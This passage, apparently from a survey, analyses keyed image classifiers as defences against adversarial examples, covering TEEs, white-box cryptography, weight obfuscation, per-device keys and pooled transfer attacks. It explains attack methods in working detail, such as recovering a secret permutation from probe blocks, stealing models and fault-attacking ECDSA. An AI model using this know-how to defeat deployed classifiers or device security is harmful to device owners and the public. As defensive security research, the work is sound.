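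A key store prevents some attacks. Someone who only unpacks the app finds an encrypted seed, and copying the app's files to another phone doesn't help. *KeyDroid* (2025), a survey of 490,119 Android apps, describes the purpose of such hardware as protecting credentials from an adversary who has compromised the main operating system, such as a malicious app. The victim in that case is the phone's owner, who is the attacker here. The owner can also mount a query attack by running the device, without touching the key store.

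### Shuffling inside a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run custom code, so the device could shuffle the picture there. Common TEEs include TrustZone, in the Arm processors of most phones, and SGX, in some Intel processors. The shuffled picture must not leave the TEE, because an attacker can read the permutation from two of its blocks. The TEE therefore also has to run at least the network's first layer.

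For a vision transformer, this doesn't help. The patch embedding turns a block b into

$$z(b) = WPb + c$$

where P is the secret permutation, W the learned matrix and c everything that doesn't depend on the picture, including the position code that the network adds to each patch. Suppose that z leaves the TEE and the rest of the network runs outside. The attacker sends in a black block, whose values are all 0, and reads off c. Next comes a block that is black except for a value of 255 at position l. If eₗ is the block with a 1 at position l and zeros elsewhere, then

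$$\frac{z(255\,e_l) - z(0)}{255} = (WP)_l$$

which is column l of the product WP. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole product after n + 1 blocks, or 49 blocks for M = 4 and 769 for M = 16.

In the toy example, W is the single row (1, −1, 0, 2) and the permutation is v = (3, 0, 2, 1). Let c be 5. A black block gives 5, and setting each of the four positions to 255 in turn gives −250, 515, 5 and 260. Subtracting 5 and dividing by 255 gives (−1, 2, 0, 1), which is WP.

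The constant c differs from patch to patch because of the position code, but the attacker can find it for every patch with one black picture. A 224 by 224 photograph holds 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so the attacker needs one black picture and four others. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same block size, the attacker needs 193 pictures in total.

With WP in front of the exposed layers, the attacker has an ordinary classifier for plain pictures and can run PGD on it.

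This result is derived, not measured, but the attack is hard to prevent with small changes to the design. Any 769 blocks will do as long as none can be written as a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, so blocks from ordinary photographs also work. With photographs, the attacker would want more blocks to average out rounding errors, because neighbouring pixels are so similar. Convolutional networks have filters that cross block boundaries, but their first layer is still linear, so the attacker can change one input value at a time and record every output that changes.

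A manufacturer could wire the camera straight to the TEE so the attacker never knows the exact pixel values. The attacker could still use Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), which needs only the exposed weights and labelled images.

LINAC isn't linear, so an attacker couldn't recover it from n + 1 blocks. But if its encoding leaves the TEE, the attacker can use the device to run the forward pass for BPDA.

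### How many layers have to go inside?

If the TEE also runs several nonlinear layers, the attacker can't recover the hidden part by solving linear equations. But they can still send in images and train a substitute model on the resulting input-output pairs.

The best evidence on partly shielded networks concerns ordinary classifiers whose owners want to prevent theft. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five published designs that keep part of a network in a TEE and run the rest on a graphics processor (GPU). Their attacker starts from a public network, copies in all the exposed weights, and trains the result on labels obtained by querying the device. The number of queries is less than 1% of the training set's size.

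The table shows how well this worked against an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of adversarial examples computed on the stolen copy that also fooled the original. The perturbation budget was 0.03 (just under 8/255).

| Part hidden in the TEE | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Adversarial examples that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 100% |
| The last layer | 87.55% | 100% |
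| The largest 1% of the weights | 89.92% | 99.73% |
| A random 20% of the layers | 92.61% | 99.73% |
| Nonlinear layers, with the other weights obfuscated | 91.58% | 100% |
| The whole network | 19.88% | 9.12% |

The remaining design hides the first four layers, so it most closely resembles a keyed classifier with its front end in a TEE. The stolen copy reached 93.94% accuracy.

These attacks benefit from a public network that resembles the victim, and one was available because the owners had trained their networks from public ones. A keyed classifier trained from scratch would give the attacker a worse starting point, but the keyed transformers of MaungMaung and colleagues also started from a public model.

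Hiding more layers helps only when almost all of them are hidden. Designs that hide layers from the input side had to run an average of 94.88% of the arithmetic inside the TEE to make the network as hard to steal as a fully hidden one. This share varied so much between networks and data sets that Zhang and colleagues saw no way to predict it without running the attacks.

Running a whole network inside the TEE is slow. On a desktop computer with SGX, three networks processed 6.56, 7.67 and 1.55 pictures a second entirely inside the TEE, compared with 495, 289 and 103 on the GPU, which was between 37 and 76 times faster. None of the TEE versions could keep up with a camera recording 30 frames a second. On phones, TrustZone may offer only up to 30 megabytes of memory, while the fully fine-tuned keyed transformer of MaungMaung and colleagues takes up about 350.

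The 9.12% in the last row is also evidence only that a poor copy produces poor adversarial examples, not that a fully hidden network is robust. An owner can instead query the device directly. Even at 7.67 pictures a second, the 2,000 queries that AprilPyone and Kiya allowed the Square attack take less than four and a half minutes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the device returns only a label, as all 24 popular apps they checked did. That rules out Square, which needs scores, but not HopSkipJump.

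### Pelta hides the gradient

Pelta, a defence for federated learning, puts much less in the TEE. In federated learning, many devices train a model together and each holds a copy, which a dishonest participant could use to make adversarial examples for the others. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, hide only the first steps of the network and their gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the picture is a product of one factor per layer, so an attacker who lacks the factors nearest the picture can't complete it.

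For their largest vision transformer, the hidden part is 1.34% of the model and takes up an estimated 15.16 megabytes, while the rest runs unprotected.

The effect looks large against general attacks. The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each network classified correctly, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or 8/255. That transformer's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 99.2% under PGD and from 0.0% to 90.6% under APGD. A 56-layer convolutional network kept only 57.1% accuracy under APGD.

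These tests used a weak attacker, which replaced the hidden factors with a random, untrained upsampling filter that stretches the last visible gradient to the size of the picture. A transformer's patch embedding mixes up the pixel positions, so the filter's output is largely unrelated to the true gradient. In a convolutional network the visible gradient keeps the picture's layout, which probably explains why the attack did better there. Queyrut and colleagues accept that an attacker could train an approximation of the hidden layers, but leave that to future work. They simulated the TEE and did not measure its speed.

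The n + 1 argument applies to the transformers of Queyrut and colleagues. The hidden steps cut the picture into patches, multiply each patch by a learned matrix, add a learned position code, and pass the result out of the TEE to the later layers. An attacker can separate the matrix from the position code with one black picture, although Queyrut and colleagues expect that hiding both stops the attacker from recovering either with certainty. On 224 by 224 pictures with 16 by 16 patches, five pictures give the matrix, and multiplying the visible gradient by the matrix's transpose gives the exact gradient for the picture. Accuracy under attack should then fall back to what it was without Pelta.

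The designers concede that Pelta offers no protection against black-box attacks, so an owner who only runs the device is unaffected.

### Disguising what leaves the TEE

TEESlice, the design that Zhang and colleagues propose after breaking the others, disguises the numbers it sends out. To have the GPU apply a linear layer g to a secret value h, the TEE adds a random number r and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime p:

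$$h_e = (h + r) \bmod p, \qquad g(h) = \big(g(h_e) - g(r)\big) \bmod p$$

Suppose h is 100, r is 950, p is 1,009 and g doubles its input. The GPU receives 100 + 950 − 1,009 = 41 and returns 82. The TEE subtracts g(r) = 1,900 to get −1,818, then adds 1,009 twice to get 200, which is g(100). If r is new each time, an observer who sees the 41 learns nothing about h.

In a keyed classifier, the TEE could shuffle the picture, disguise it, and send it to the GPU to be multiplied by W. Neither the shuffled picture nor the layer's output would then appear in ordinary memory, so the n + 1 argument would fail. But the weights on the GPU would still come from a network trained on shuffled pictures, and PBA needs only those weights.

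TEESlice avoids this by keeping every weight that depends on private training data inside the TEE. The GPU runs only a public network, and small private pieces in the TEE adapt that network to the owner's task. These pieces account for 4.95% of the arithmetic on average. On the test desktop, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, fast enough for video. For the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network in the table, a stolen copy reached 31.40% accuracy, and 14.99% of its adversarial examples transferred.

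Nobody appears to have built a keyed classifier this way, and there may be little reason to. If an attacker can't see the private weights, the scores or any intermediate result, an ordinary classifier in the same TEE is as hard to copy as a keyed one. The key would matter only if the weights leaked and the key didn't, which is unlikely if both are in the same hardware. With or without a key, the owner can still query the device.

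### When the hardware fails

All of this assumes that attackers cannot extract secrets from the TEE. Zhang et al. and Queyrut et al. both exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, although Zhang et al. note that TEEs are known to be vulnerable to them.

Recent attacks on phones are more direct. In March 2026, Android Authority reported that researchers at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, had taken 45 seconds to break into a Nothing CMF Phone 1 with a MediaTek processor. They connected it to a laptop and never started Android. According to SecurityBrief UK, they recovered the phone's PIN, decrypted its storage and extracted the secret phrases that unlock several cryptocurrency wallets. Malwarebytes' *This Android vulnerability can break your lock screen in under 60 seconds* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-20435, which affects certain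 MediaTek chips that use a TEE from Trustonic. These chips are reportedly in about one in four Android phones, mostly cheaper models.

Trustonic denied that its software was at fault, telling Android Authority that the same version had no such problem on other manufacturers' chips. Ledger located the weakness in MediaTek's secure boot chain, the code that checks and starts the system before Android loads. Which company is responsible makes little difference to the security of a secret stored on the phone.

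Ledger separately targeted the boot ROM of MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 processor, the first code the chip runs, which runs with the highest privileges. Particle.news' *Ledger Discloses Unpatchable Boot-ROM Flaw in MediaTek Dimensity 7300*, an automated news summary, reports that the researchers used precisely timed electromagnetic pulses to make the chip skip a check. Each attempt took about a second and succeeded between 0.1% and 1% of the time, so a success took about two to 17 minutes on average. The code is part of the silicon, so no update can repair it. MediaTek reportedly replied that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip.

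Both attacks need physical access, and the boot ROM attack also needs special equipment. For most phone users, this limits the danger to someone stealing the phone or having a few minutes alone with it. These requirements don't stop an owner who wants the key to the classifier on their own phone. An attacker who can extract a PIN and storage keys from a phone can probably also extract a shuffling key from its TEE. A separate chip like StrongBox might still protect its keys, but such chips are built to store keys and perform small cryptographic operations, not to classify images.

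### Hiding the key in the program

White-box cryptography tries to protect a key without special hardware, by mixing it into the program's code and tables so thoroughly that someone who can watch and alter every step still can't extract it. Companies want this for uses such as copy protection, since a film player has to decrypt films on the customer's machine.

The WhibOx contests test how well code can hide a secret key. Programmers submit code that contains a key, and anyone may try to extract it. The 2017 and 2019 contests used AES, the standard encryption cipher, and the 2021 contest used ECDSA, a common digital signature method.

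| Contest | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, AES | 94 | All broken, all but 13 within a day |
| 2019, AES | 27 | Three outlasted the contest and fell later |
| 2021, ECDSA | 97 | All broken within two days |

The best 2017 entry went unbroken for about four weeks. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* names the entry's designers as Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, who also led the WhibOx scoreboard in 2019. The 2017 rules allowed up to 50 megabytes of source code and one second of running time, far more than AES needs, so the designers had plenty of room to obfuscate the code.

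The 2021 entries fell quickly partly because attackers could tamper with the programs. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures* finds such programs especially vulnerable to fault attacks, in which the attacker corrupts a value partway through the calculation. An ECDSA signature of a message with checksum h consists of two numbers, r and s, that satisfy sk = h + rd (modulo a public number). Here d is the secret key and k a one-time secret. The contest rules required the program to use the same k whenever it signs the same message. An attacker can therefore sign a message normally, then sign it again while corrupting r into r′, and get

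$$sk = h + rd, \qquad s'k = h + r'd$$

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, so the attacker can solve for d.

Such attacks need little skill once automated. Ledger's *Black-box attacks on white-box ECDSA* (2022) describes a general tool that broke 84 of the 97 entries without knowledge of how they worked. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, written by the team that broke the most entries and the team that designed the two winners, calls the problem "open and challenging". WhibOx says that some companies rely on home-made designs whose security depends on keeping the technique secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle warns against.

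White-box cryptography tries to hide a key in a program while leaving the program usable. Even a perfect version would not protect keyed shuffling, because the inputs and outputs of two blocks reveal the whole permutation, however well the code is disguised. AES would stay secure, because no number of inputs and outputs reveals its key. If the programmer merges the shuffling with the network's first layer, the inputs and outputs of n + 1 blocks reveal the product of the two.

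LINAC would gain more from obfuscation, because its outputs don't directly reveal its key. But an attacker can copy the obfuscated program to another computer and use it for the forward pass of BPDA without understanding the code.

### Scrambling the weights

Some tools obfuscate the network itself. ShadowNet, which appears in the earlier table, hides the nonlinear layers. It runs the convolutional layers outside the TEE and disguises their weights by adding a random mask to each filter, storing the masks among the filters as decoys, and shuffling the order.

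Zhang and colleagues removed the masks and then undid the shuffling. To remove the masks, the attacker subtracts the stored filters from one another in every possible pair. If a real weight is 0.1 and its mask 7.3, the layer stores 7.4 and 7.3, and their difference is the weight. Masks contain much larger numbers than real weights, so most other pairs leave large random numbers, and the attacker discards those results. To undo the shuffling, the attacker compares each recovered filter with those of the public network that the owner started from and gives it the position of the closest match. This put more than 95% of the filters back in the right place.

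This experiment also suggests that when a keyed transformer is made from a public model, fine-tuning may not stop an attacker from matching its patch embedding with the public one. The networks in the experiment had also been trained further on the owner's data, and the closest match was still nearly always the right one.

Renaming functions and encrypting files would slow down an attacker who has to read the code, but these steps matter less against a tool like DeMistify, which calls the app's own functions. Obfuscation can't change what those functions return without also changing the app's answers, so a query attack needs the same number of queries with or without it.

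## If one device is broken, do devices with other keys stay safe?

Devices with other keys are safer than devices that share the broken one's key, but published tests don't show that they are safe from a determined attacker. Designers who give each device its own key accept that owners can fool their own devices, but claim that adversarial examples made on one device fail on the others. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from attacks that transfer badly between any two networks, with or without keys.

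*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with security cameras. An attacker may get only one attempt at the camera in a bank vault, which is too few for a query attack, but can buy a cheap home camera from the same manufacturer and work on it for months. If both cameras run the same classifier, an adversarial example for one works on the other.

### Sitatapatra gives each device its own limits

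Sitatapatra extends the Taboo Trap, the same group's alarm for activations that exceed secret limits. It adds two small modules to each convolutional layer. The first, the detector, computes a polynomial of every activation x and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold t:

$$a_n x^n + a_{n-1} x^{n-1} + \dots + a_0 > t$$

The coefficients and the threshold come from the key. Training works as in the Taboo Trap, again with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean pictures. In the designers' main test, the two devices had these keys:

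$$2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1x^2 - x + 2 < 3$$

The networks use ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero. If the detector reads the activations after ReLU, solving the polynomial inequalities shows that the first key allows values from 0 to 0.28 and the second allows values from 0 to 10.9, so each key only sets an upper limit, as in the Taboo Trap.

The second module, the guard, rescales the layer's channels, which are the outputs of its separate filters. It averages each channel over the picture, multiplies the averages by a small trained matrix φ, and multiplies the results by random numbers γ between 0 and 1, which the key determines:

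$$h(x) = x \cdot \big(\gamma \cdot \mathrm{pool}(x)\,\phi\big)$$

Networks with different γ have to learn different weights, so their gradients should point in different directions. Together, the two modules increase a network's arithmetic by 0.64% to 7.45%, so even a cheap device could run them.

Shumailov and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one device and tested them on another with the same architecture but a different key. The table gives their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The second column is the average largest change to any colour value, converted to the 0 to 255 scale.

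| Attack | Largest change | Accuracy, first device | Accuracy, second device | Alarms on second device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM), ε = 0.02 | 5 | 39.29% | 59.41% | 1.15% |
| One step, ε = 0.05 | 13 | 30.18% | 44.74% | 0.75% |
| One step, ε = 0.15 | 33 | 11.51% | 24.01% | 93.02% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8 | 12.12% | 61.09% | 0.30% |
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 26 | 3.75% | 77.27% | 7.63% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 64 | 2.73% | 20.55% | 95.50% |

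The alarm works when the attacker changes the picture a lot, but it missed nearly all the small changes, which people are least likely to notice. The paper says the alarm detects more than 95% of all adversarial examples on this network, but in the table this is true only of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which changed some values by about 64 levels. The designers say they reported their worst-performing keys and that tighter limits detect more. Tighter limits also make the network harder to train.

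PGD with changes of about 8 levels lowered the second device's accuracy from a reported 93.58% on clean inputs to 61%, and almost never set off the alarm. The 93.58% is doubtful because the clean accuracies reported for the defended networks match those for the undefended ones to the second decimal, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

The paper doesn't report PGD on a pair of undefended networks, so we can't tell how much of the second device's remaining accuracy under that attack is due to the keys. It does report the one-step attack at ε = 0.02 on such a pair. The second network kept 50.16% accuracy without Sitatapatra and about nine points more with it. But the defence also raised accuracy on the device the attack was computed on, from 18.05% to 39.29%. The second network's error rate was 61% as high as the first network's without the defence and 67% as high with it. The nine-point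 gain therefore seems to come from the defence weakening the attack, and there is no sign that the attack's errors transferred less.

### How different must two keys be, and can a key identify the culprit?

If two devices have similar keys, adversarial examples made for one can also work on the other. Shumailov and colleagues tried the keys 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 and 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 on a small digit classifier. Adversarial examples made with the second key worked almost as well on a device with the first, but not the other way round. The alarm still caught a relatively large share of them. Solving the inequalities shows that the keys allow activations up to 0.28 and 0.22, so the devices had almost the same limit. A manufacturer would have to space the limits well apart, which leaves far fewer useful keys than there are polynomials. The designers suggest using different polynomials in different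 layers and channels to increase the number of useful keys.

The differences between keys may also help an investigator work out which device an attacker opened, because an adversarial example carries traces of the network it was computed on. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. Shumailov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of four keys an adversarial picture came from, and tested it on 10,000 new pictures. It was right for 72% of the pictures from the one-step attack, compared with 25% for guessing. When they mixed in pictures from DeepFool and from Carlini and Wagner's attack, its accuracy fell to 40%.

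This could help a manufacturer that has a few large customers, each with its own key. It is much less useful for a mass-market product. If there were a million keys, the classifier would have to pick the right one out of a million, and if many devices share a key, a correct answer identifies only the group that shares it.

### One public transformer, many keys

MaungMaung and colleagues intended their keyed ImageNet transformers for a fleet in which every phone or car has its own key and its own fine-tuned copy of the public model. They argue that if an attacker reverse-engineers one device, adversarial examples made on it won't transfer to the others.

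They computed adversarial examples on the public transformer and on a copy fine-tuned with a guessed key. The owner of another device in the fleet would have the second kind of model, so this is the most direct published test of the claim. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Fine-tuning | Block size | Clean | Attack from the public model | Attack from a model with another key |
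|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| All weights | 8 | 82.62% | 78.84% | 80.68% |
| All weights | 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

With full fine-tuning, breaking one device seems to give the attacker no advantage against the others, because the public model was a better source of adversarial examples than the broken device's model. With LoRA at block size 16, breaking one device is enough to defeat nearly all the others.

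The LoRA result shows that a fleet can fail all at once even if every device has a different key. A different key protects the other devices only if it leads to a network that makes different mistakes. Part of the reason may be that LoRA can make only a limited correction. To cancel a permutation P exactly, fine-tuning would have to replace the patch embedding W with WPᵀ, because (WPᵀ)(Pb) = Wb. A random permutation of 768 values alters nearly all of the 768 independent directions in a patch, but the LoRA setting in these tests can correct W in only 16. The networks must compensate for the rest of the shuffling in some other way, and the transfer results suggest that they all do so similarly. This doesn't explain why larger blocks did so much worse.

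### A weak test of transfer

AutoAttack, which produced all the figures in the table, is a poor test of the full fine-tuning result. It is designed to test a network that the attacker has, and against LINAC its examples transferred much worse than PGD's. An attacker who needs an image to work on a different device would choose a method designed for transfer.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer attacks using 24 public models for each data set and 11 attack algorithms, most of which have additions meant to improve transfer. Some carry momentum from one step to the next, some alter the picture randomly at each step so that the change doesn't depend on fine details, and some target the network's intermediate layers. The paper reports accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations. An undefended ImageNet network fell from 80.4% clean accuracy to 0.0%,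 although the attacker never had its weights. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture still had 36.2% accuracy.

MaungMaung and colleagues tried one attack method, with one source model for each block size and type of fine-tuning. Their transformers might also resist the other methods, but 80% accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't show that they do.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of attack affects how well adversarial examples transfer between networks with different keys. AprilPyone and Kiya found that examples made on a surrogate with another key fooled their shuffling classifier on 5.07% of images. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (2022) ran four attacks between 18-layer networks that shuffle 4 by 4 blocks with different keys, and the attacks succeeded on 25.84%, 15.28%, 0.27% and 15.79% of images. Iijima and colleagues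 nevertheless treat low transfer between differently keyed transformers as an established property and build their ensemble on it.

Sitawarin and colleagues also propose PubDef, a keyless defence that trains a network on adversarial examples computed in advance on three or four public models. On ImageNet, it had 63.0% accuracy under the strongest of the 264 attacks and 78.6% on clean images. A manufacturer could adapt the idea by training each new device's network on adversarial examples from devices already sold. That would give some protection against attacks transferred from one device to another, but an attacker with a device's weights could break it as easily as before. PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0% when the attacker had the weights, and its designers say it is suitable only if the weights stay secret.

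### Is it the key or the training?

Each of MaungMaung and colleagues' networks is equivalent to an ordinary transformer with a rearranged first layer, because the shuffled blocks fit inside the transformer's patches. Two devices with different keys therefore run the equivalent of two ordinary transformers with different weights. Researchers have studied for years whether attacks transfer between ordinary networks, and the key affects transfer only through the weights.

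The key can still matter during training. Two copies of the public transformer fine-tuned on plain pictures begin as the same function and probably stay similar. If the developer shuffles each copy's pictures with a different key, the copies begin as different functions of the plain picture and may end up further apart. MaungMaung and colleagues don't report the control needed to measure this effect. They would have had to fine-tune two transformers without keys, attack one, and test the same adversarial pictures on the other.

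Some perturbations also look the same under every key. Shuffling moves values around within a block, so if the attacker adds the same amount to all the values in a block, shuffling has no effect on the change. For any such perturbation δ and any key K,

$$t(x + \delta, K) = t(x, K) + \delta$$

A 224 by 224 photograph contains 3,136 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. At 4/255, the attacker can raise or lower each block as a whole by up to 4 levels, which gives about as many free choices as there are colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who owns one device could run PGD restricted to these changes. The result might still fail on another device because the networks differ, but the different key would not be the reason. This attack is an inference from the algebra, and MaungMaung and colleagues did not test it. It would be weakest at block size 16, where a photograph has only 196 blocks.

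The test also assumes that the victim's weights stay secret. If the manufacturer keeps each device's weights on a download server and protects only the keys, an attacker who gets the victim's file can use Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA) without opening any device. The manufacturer therefore has to protect both the key and the weights of each device.

### Different copies for different buyers

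In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) study the same problem without scrambling the input. They consider a seller who gives every buyer a slightly different classifier. One buyer probes their own car's classifier, alters a road sign so that the car misreads it, and waits for another buyer to drive past. The researchers call this a replication attack. They assume that the attacker sees only labels, because secure hardware hides the weights, but can make about a million queries.

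Their simplest defence is to train each copy from scratch with a different random seed. This is the control missing from the work on keyed transformers, though for different networks and attacks. They used a 19-layer network and three label-only attacks: the boundary attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, which uses the local shape of the decision boundary. The table shows how often an adversarial example that fooled the attacker's CIFAR-10 copy also fooled the victim's.

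| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% |
| Same network, secretly mixed class scores | 22.7% | 34.0% | 20.5% |
| Same network, secret attractors | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Separate training and secret attractors | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% |

About 94% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples failed to transfer between networks that were trained separately without a key. Minimal changes like HopSkipJump's transfer badly even without a key, so a low transfer rate between two keyed devices is not by itself evidence that the key has any effect.

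The other defences take less computation because they modify one trained network. The defence in the second row rearranges the class scores in a secret order and adds a fraction of them to the original scores, so lowering the score for "cat" may also require lowering the score for "truck". There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to rearrange ten classes, which limits the number of different copies.

The most effective method adds attractors. A small extra program takes secret directions in the space of pictures and measures how far the picture lies from a regular series of points along them. It turns these distances into an additional score for each class:

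$$\mathcal{M}_i(x) \propto \mathcal{M}(x) + \mathcal{R}_{k_i}(x)$$

Here 𝓜 is the original network, shared by every buyer, and 𝓡 is the extra program with buyer i's secret seed kᵢ. The extra scores rise and fall steeply many times as a picture changes. An attack that follows the scores usually climbs the nearest peak, and the peaks are in different places in another buyer's copy. Clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.5%.

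Whether other devices stay safe depends entirely on whether the hardware stops an attacker from reading its memory. An attacker who can read it finds 𝓜 and 𝓡 as separate parts, and can discard 𝓡 and run PGD on 𝓜. Every other buyer has the same 𝓜, so an attacker who changes the input more than is needed to fool 𝓜 could probably overcome the ripples on all the other devices too. Attractors therefore work well against an attacker who can only run the device, but poorly against one who can open it.

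### What if the attacker opens several devices?

An attacker can buy more than one device, or several attackers can cooperate. Each additional device helps them distinguish weaknesses shared by all devices from those specific to one.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that 5% of the adversarial examples found on one device exploit a shared weakness and fool every device. The other 95% exploit a peculiarity of that device and have a 20% chance of fooling any other one. The attacker keeps only the examples that fool all n devices they own. If s is the share of common weaknesses and q the chance for the rest, the success rate on a new device is

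$$\frac{s + (1-s)\,q^{\,n}}{s + (1-s)\,q^{\,n-1}}$$

This gives a success rate of 24% with one device, 37% with two, 65% with three and 89% with four. With four devices, only about 58 of 1,000 examples pass the filtering, but that is enough for an attacker who needs one good picture. If there were no shared weaknesses (s = 0), the rate would stay at 20% however many devices the attacker bought.

Zhang and colleagues' networks evidently share weaknesses. They averaged the outputs of several copies, attacked the average and kept the examples that fooled every copy in the pool. The attack's success rate on a new copy rose as the pool grew, both for separately trained copies and for copies that also had attractors, though more gradually than in the simple model. For attractors with a fixed weight, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found in *Adaptive Attractors* that the increase was linear, and they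 expect the rate to reach 100% with enough copies.

*Adaptive Attractors* tries to stop the increase by varying the strength of the attractors. They are strong when the two highest class scores are nearly equal or far apart, and weak in between. As an attack moves a picture from one region to the next, the ripples keep changing size. The pooled attack's success rate on a new copy levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies.

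That figure has two weaknesses. First, the defence made attacks fail more often even on the attacker's own copy, where HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 97.5% to 44.3%. The underlying network was no more robust than before, so the attacks were probably getting stuck in the ripples, a form of obfuscated gradients. An attacker who knows the design could try attacking only the original network's part of the score. Second, a pooled version of the boundary attack still became more successful as copies were added. The researchers could run it with at most ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on a set of traffic signs, and say they can't tell whether its success rate would have levelled off.

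MaungMaung and colleagues did not test pooled attacks on their keyed transformers, but such an attack would be easy to run. The attacker would read the key and weights of, say, five devices and average their gradients with respect to the plain picture. All five gradients would be meaningful because each network would be used with its correct key, unlike in AprilPyone and Kiya's averaging over 30 wrong keys. Pooling ten LINAC classifiers with different keys lowered the target's accuracy only about six points further than using a single one.

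Pooling models does not always help the attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked three groups of four public models, each group as a whole. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these pooled attacks, compared with 88.6% under the best attack from a single model. But PubDef had trained on attacks from the same four types of model, whereas a keyed transformer has had no such training. The devices in a fleet are also much more alike than a set of public models, because they share an architecture, training images and a starting network.

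### What does it cost to issue a key, and to replace one?

Full fine-tuning took MaungMaung and colleagues about 900 minutes on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, or 60 GPU-hours per key. LoRA took about 1,200 minutes on one, or 20 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $2, each key costs $120 with full fine-tuning and $40 with LoRA. A carmaker might accept the higher price. Giving each of a million phones its own key through full fine-tuning would take 60 million GPU-hours, or almost seven years on a thousand GPUs.

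Kiya and colleagues' method of reordering a transformer's first layer to match a new key takes almost no computation, but it doesn't protect the other devices when one is broken. Every device gives the same answer to every plain image, so an adversarial example for one works on all of them. Fine-tuning takes more computation, but it makes the networks differ from one another, which reordering does not.

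Giving each copy different attractors takes fewer resources than training separate networks. Each copy needs an extra 2 kilobytes of storage and 0.4 milliseconds of computation per picture, on top of the network's 3.5 milliseconds. Training a separate network of the same kind took 3,800 seconds and 78 megabytes. But attractors protect the other devices only as long as the hardware keeps them secret.

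Shumailov and colleagues propose using fewer keys than one per device, which they say would be impractical for products that cost a few dollars. A camera maker could train a separate key for each bank, and divide its mass-market cameras into perhaps several dozen families that each share one. They note that some makers of pay-television smartcards do this. With 36 families, full fine-tuning at MaungMaung and colleagues' rate would take 2,160 GPU-hours, or about 23 days on their four processors.

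Families limit how many devices one break exposes, but they don't stop an attacker who can buy many devices. If the families are equally common and the attacker buys at random, each device has a 1 in 36 chance of matching a particular victim's family. On average, the attacker needs 36 devices to find a match and about 150 to collect every family. At 30 dollars per camera, the full collection would cost about 4,500 dollars and contain the exact key and weights of every device the manufacturer sells.

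Replacing a key takes as much work as issuing one, because the new key needs a new network. When every device has its own key, a leaked key usually doesn't need replacing, because the attacker already owns the only device that uses it. This doesn't hold for devices that change hands, such as rental cars. A customer could copy the key and weights, return the car, and prepare adversarial road signs for the next driver. To prevent this, the rental company would have to install a new key and a new 350-megabyte network after each customer.

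In a family scheme, a leak affects everyone who shares the key, and the manufacturer has to retrain the family's network and send it to all of them. The attacker's own device, or one they buy later, may receive the new key too. The manufacturer also has to repeat the fine-tuning for every key whenever it improves the classifier, so an update takes 36 training runs for 36 families and a million for a million devices with their own keys.

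## Could a defence that rests on a secret be sound in principle?

A defence that rests on a secret can be sound in principle for some specially built classification problems, where adversarial examples exist but finding one is as hard as forging a digital signature. Nobody has a comparable proof for photographs, and the classifier in the proof contains no secret, whereas keyed shuffling relies on a secret key in the classifier.

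Garg, Jha and colleagues gave the proof in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019). Designers of keyed classifiers, including Rusu and colleagues, cite it as theoretical support, as does *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*. Whether it supports these classifiers depends on its assumptions.

### Hard to find instead of absent

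Most work on provable robustness tries to show that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Cryptographers usually accept a weaker guarantee. Someone with unlimited time could break almost any cipher by trying every key, but the cipher is still useful because no real computer can finish the search. Garg and colleagues asked whether a classifier could be safe in the same way.

They define safety through a game, as cryptographers do:

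1. The developer trains a classifier on random examples.
2. The attacker receives a new example x and its correct label.
3. The attacker may draw more examples and send the classifier any inputs they like, as long as the whole attack is efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input.
4. The attacker hands in a changed version x′. They win if x′ differs from x in at most b bits and the classifier gives it a wrong label.

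A classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than the classifier makes mistakes anyway.

Keyed shuffling already fails at step 3 because the attacker can use a query attack such as Square, which AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model excludes.

### A classifier that checks signatures

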